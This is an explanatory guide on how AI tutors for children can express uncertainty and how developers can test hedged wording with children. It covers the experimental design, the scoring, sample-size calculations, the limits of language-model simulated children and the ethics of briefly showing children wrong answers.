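Under the same standards, products should avoid saying "You can trust me" and should remind learners that AI can't replace human relationships, for example by saying "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this". That reminder would also work as the next step after an uncertain answer. But if products regularly use it for social reasons, pupils can't take it as a sign of doubt, so uncertain answers need their own wording.

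The Department for Education also expects products to start with hints and to show a full solution only after the learner has made a real attempt. A tutor may therefore hold back an answer it has, and a pupil could think it doesn't know. Saying "Try the first step, then we'll check it together" avoids this confusion, whereas "Hmm, what could it be?" falsely suggests that the tutor is unsure.

The standards' sections on cognitive development, governance, and design and testing set no rule for how a product should express uncertainty. More practical advice may follow, because the department is working with the University of Oxford on an online resource that will illustrate the standards. The university's *Call for Submissions* asks for visual examples of imagined products and conversations. An example of a chatbot that admits doubt without saying "I" would fill a gap.

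## Testing an assistant's expressions of uncertainty with children

A hedge works if it helps children reject wrong answers without also making them reject right ones. A developer can test this by showing children right and wrong answers, with some of each stated flatly and some hedged, and recording what the children believe, whether they check the answer, and whom they ask next. Comparing two versions requires roughly 65 to 80 children per version, and more if the effect is small. Adults and language models playing children can help prepare the test but can't replace the children.

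### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether "I think it's..." helps eight-year-olds.

1. **Write 16 questions that the children can't already answer.** Try them on a few other eight-year-olds first. If a child knows the answer, the test measures her knowledge and not her response to the wording.
2. **Cross accuracy with wording.** Each child gets four right answers stated flatly, four right answers with the hedge, four wrong answers stated flatly and four wrong answers with the hedge. Rotate the questions between these cells from child to child, so that one very believable answer can't favour the hedge. Keep the answers about equally long, since longer explanations made adults more confident.
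3. **Measure belief.** After each answer, the child picks the assistant's answer, a different answer or "I can't tell".
4. **Measure checking.** Leave a printed guide with the correct facts within reach, but don't tell the child to use it. Record whether she opens it and what her final answer is.

The questions could be about animals on an invented planet, so that no child would know the answers beforehand or go home with a false belief about a real animal. But children might treat these questions as a guessing game, so it is worth also asking about some obscure real facts to see if the results differ.

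Children could also check replies on screen. Ozturk and colleagues used chatbot-building software with a "Fact Check" button that sent a reply to a second model for review. They suggest that future studies log when children accept, question or fact-check a reply, rather than rely only on what children say about trust. For this test, a printed guide is safer than a second model, which could also be wrong.

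Testing how hedging affects which assistant a child asks next requires a separate experiment, because a child who has seen both wordings can't show which one put her off. One group should use an assistant that never hedges, and another should use one that hedges where the real model would. At the end, each child hears a new question and, before either assistant answers, chooses between the one she has used and an unfamiliar one that sounds sure. The UROP Symposium's *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* describes an ongoing study with a similar final step, in which children aged 7 to 14 choose whether an informant that made an error or one that made none should answer three new questions.

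### The score

The main score is the share of the assistant's right answers that a child accepts minus the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. She counts as accepting an answer if she still gives it after having a chance to check it. The numbers in this table are invented. Hedge A is "I think it's..." and Hedge B is "I'm not sure about this one. You can look on page 12."

| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
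|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Hedge A | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Hedge B | 85% | 45% | 40 |

Hedge A lowered children's belief in right and wrong answers equally, so it didn't help them tell which were right. Hedge B led children to check the guide, where they confirmed most of the right answers and caught many of the wrong ones.

In this test, the hedge falls on right and wrong answers equally often. A real assistant should hedge more often when it is wrong, and then even Hedge A can help. The assistant in the earlier 100-answer example gave 76 right and 4 wrong answers flatly, and hedged 10 right and 10 wrong ones. If it used Hedge A, children would accept:

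- **Right answers:** (76 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.70) / 86 = 88%
- **Wrong answers:** (4 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.60) / 14 = 66%

The score rises to 22, and with Hedge B it would be 34. If the assistant put Hedge A on all 100 answers, the score would fall back to 10.

This calculation assumes that children react to a hedge the same way no matter how often they see one. Adults may not, because in the experiment with puzzle pieces, people accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves when other moves were hedged. The two-group experiment tests the assumption directly. It needs more wrong answers than the real assistant would give, or there would be too few to measure. With eight right and eight wrong answers, the developer can match how often the real assistant hedges each kind by hedging one of the right answers and six of the wrong ones.

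The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, even though most answers are right. Suppose a hedge cut acceptance from 90% to 60% for right answers and from 80% to 40% for wrong ones. The score would double from 10 to 20. But over 100 answers, 86 of them right, a child would reject about 26 more right answers and only about 6 more wrong ones. Developers should therefore report both acceptance rates alongside the score.

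### How many children

The covered-box experiment by Birch and colleagues gives a starting point. Five- and six-year-olds favoured the confident woman on 57% of trials when both women had looked inside the boxes and 48% when neither had. The standard deviations, which measure how widely children's scores spread around the average, were 0.19 and 0.18, or about 0.185 overall. Dividing the difference by the spread gives the standardised effect, d:

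d = (0.57 − 0.48) / 0.185 ≈ 0.49

The usual formula for the number of children in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d² ≈ 66

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it is real, which is called 80% power. Birch and colleagues excluded 53 of the 555 children they tested, for reasons such as not finishing. At that rate, a developer who needs 66 children would need to recruit about 73.

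Even that could be too few, because the published percentages are rounded and the test statistic for the same comparison implies an effect nearer 0.45, which would require about 77 children per group. Five- and six-year-olds also showed the largest effect of the three age groups. Children of seven and over favoured the confident woman on 55% and 51% of trials, with spreads of 0.18 and 0.12. That is an effect of about 0.26, which would require about 230 children per group.

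Asking each child more questions can reduce the number of children needed. Each child in the box experiment made eight choices. Random guessing alone would give children's scores a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 8), or about 0.177, so nearly all of the observed 0.185 could be chance. With 16 choices, the standard deviation would drop to about 0.136 and the study would need about 36 children per group, provided the children didn't get bored.

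None of these figures applies exactly to the new score, which is noisier than either acceptance rate alone because it is the difference between the two. A developer should run a pilot with perhaps 20 children, measure the spread of their scores, decide how large an improvement would matter, and put those numbers into the formula.

### What can go wrong

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
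| A forced choice hides indifference | Averages near 50%, or children who alternate | Offer "I can't tell" and look at each child's pattern |
| Children invent reasons why a confident speaker knew | Explanations such as "she must have peeked" | Ask "How did it know?" and rule out the reason |
| Children forget how sure each answer sounded | Wrong answers to memory questions | Shorten the session and repeat the analysis without those who forgot |
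| Children try to please the adult | More acceptance when the researcher is watching | Have the child answer on a tablet while the researcher looks away |
| "Who is smarter?" replaces behaviour | Opinions differ from choices | Ask for opinions last and report them separately |
| Families are mostly well off | Similar homes, schools and devices | Recruit through schools in different areas |

Birch and colleagues' data probably contain an example of the first problem. When neither woman had looked, the choices of children aged seven and over had a narrower spread than coin tosses would produce. Many were probably dividing their choices between the two women, perhaps to be fair.

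According to Birch and colleagues, three-year-olds commonly assume that people have special access to information, a habit that fades by about age five. The "peeked" explanation fits this habit, which could last much longer with an AI assistant because "it looked it up" is a sensible guess at any age.

Memory questions can also make children's recall look better than it is. In the first box experiment, 82% of children correctly named the woman who had said she was guessing. There were only two women, so a child who had forgotten had a 50% chance of being right. If everyone who had forgotten chose at random, only about 64% remembered. The results had the same pattern without the children who failed the memory questions, but that analysis still included those who had forgotten but chose correctly.

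In the block experiments, the informant left the room before the child chose, so the child didn't have to contradict her to her face. An assistant can't be offended in quite the same way, but the researcher who hands over the tablet may seem to vouch for the assistant. Ideally, the researcher shouldn't know which version of the assistant the child has.

In the box experiment with two confident women, children favoured the better-informed one much more strongly when asked who was smarter than when choosing whom to learn from. A developer who asked children only which assistant seemed smarter could therefore easily overestimate how much a hedge affects their learning.

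Birch and colleagues recruited the children for that first experiment from a university's participant pool and a science museum. Children whose parents take them to science museums may have had more practice with words like "probably" than other children their age.

### Adults and language models as substitutes

Adults are easier to recruit than children, but in experiments by Gelpí and colleagues, adults gave credit for a well-placed hedge when four-year-olds didn't. Adult raters might therefore approve a hedge that has no effect on preschoolers. They can still check that the wrong answers are believable and that the hedged answers sound less sure.

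Researchers can use a language model to simulate hundreds of children in an afternoon, and an early attempt looked promising. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate 1,296 children aged one to six. The simulated children took tests of whether they understood that people can hold false beliefs. Those assigned older ages gave more correct answers and used more complex language.

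More demanding tests have since shown that a model can sound like a child without having a child's limits. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models ten tasks inspired by a standard children's intelligence test and told them to act as if they were 7, 10, 13 or 16. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 out of 1 as a seven-year-old and 0.52 as a sixteen-year-old. The researchers then added detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, based on real children's speech and writing. With these limits, its total score rose steadily from 0.41 for the youngest group to 0.50 for the oldest, but it still scored perfectly on remembering strings of digits at every age.

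Limited memory may be one reason children miss the link between how sure a speaker sounded and whether she was right. A simulated six-year-old that remembers every answer word for word is therefore a problem for testing hedges, because it could give credit for a hedge that a real six-year-old would have forgotten.

Simulated children can match real children's language without showing which answers real children would believe. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, built simulated children to test how safely chatbots respond to young users. The youngest simulated group's average utterance length was 4.2, compared with 4.1 for real children. The researchers claim only that their simulated children are plausible, since there is no large collection of real conversations between children and AI to compare them with. In *Lilo* (2026),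 which describes a practice environment with simulated peers, some children found even the language unconvincing, saying the characters' vocabulary was too mature for their age.

Long conversations make it harder for a model to stay in character. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined 130 conversations with simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. In each one, the pupil had departed from its assigned knowledge at least once. In two of the three lessons, the pupil usually departed by showing too much knowledge, such as doing subtraction correctly when it was supposed to misunderstand it.

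The researchers then gave the subtraction cases back to the model that had produced them. It broke character again in 62% of cases when given a single question, and in 70% to 90% when also given the earlier conversation. More capable models generally did better, so newer ones may break character less often. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in conversation when set to reason harder.

The most serious objection to this kind of test is that language models may not respond to small changes in wording as people do. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly altered their meaning, and the models' responses then differed notably from people's. This happened even with a model trained on responses from psychology experiments. A hedge is also a small change in wording, since "I think it's Saturn"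 adds only two words to "It's Saturn." Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human responses for every new use, so a developer testing hedges this way would have to run the experiment with children anyway.

None of these studies tested how a simulated child responds to a hedge. A researcher could have a model play the child in a published experiment, such as the one about leaves and windows, and compare its answers with those of real children at each age. The researcher would need to write new questions, because the original paper may be in the model's training data.

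Simulated participants are more useful for finding badly worded questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated people with different backgrounds. Researchers read the reasoning behind the simulated people's answers to check whether they all understood a question the same way. This could reveal, for instance, that "Do you believe it?" might refer to either the assistant's answer or its claim to be unsure. Researchers should still test the corrected question with real children.

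### Showing children wrong answers

The test requires some wrong answers, so researchers need permission to mislead children briefly. In Birch and colleagues' experiments, parents gave written consent and children agreed aloud. When the test involves an assistant, the consent form should tell parents that some answers will be false, what those answers will be about and how the researchers will correct them. The test should not include questions about health or safety.

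Telling a child which answers are wrong would spoil the experiment, but a researcher can tell every child, "This computer sometimes gets things wrong." The warning may make all the children more careful, but the comparison between the two groups is still fair if both hear it.

The chatbot-building workshops run by Ozturk and colleagues show how hidden errors can cause difficulties. The software rewrote replies to make them false whenever a separate model graded a student's instructions as unclear, unspecific or incoherent. Students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was on. The researchers reasoned that students need to see mistakes to learn about them.

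The university's ethics board approved the study, parents gave written consent, and students agreed to take part. But all students did the same activities whether or not they had consented to the research. A child whose parents had refused could therefore still have received deliberately false answers, even if the researchers didn't use her data.

The mechanism would also be a poor way to test hedges. Students who wrote weaker instructions received more false answers, so a difference in trust could come from the errors or from the students themselves. Because the rewriting stopped once the instructions were good enough, students might also have concluded that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer.

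*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer arrangement in the talking-toy version for seven- to nine-year-olds. Instructors controlled when factual errors appeared in the toy's replies, so they could plan for children to find and examine the errors, and could make sure that nobody left believing them. In one activity, children looked at the toys' mistakes and revised the replies.

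Ozturk and colleagues' description of the hidden mechanism doesn't include a step for correcting each false answer afterwards. Their software saved every test conversation, which would have made it possible to list the false answers each student had seen. A hedge test can keep the same record and use it before the child goes home:

1. Show her each wrong answer, including the ones she rejected, and give her the right one.
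2. Have her say the right answer in her own words.
3. Explain that the researchers made the assistant give wrong answers on purpose, so she doesn't think she did badly.
4. Confirm which answers were right, because preschoolers who learn that a speaker was inaccurate also discount other things that speaker told them.
5. Give her parents the list of corrections.

A week after the correction, the researchers can ask the child a few of the same questions again. If she still gives the false answers, they should correct her again and change the procedure before testing more children.
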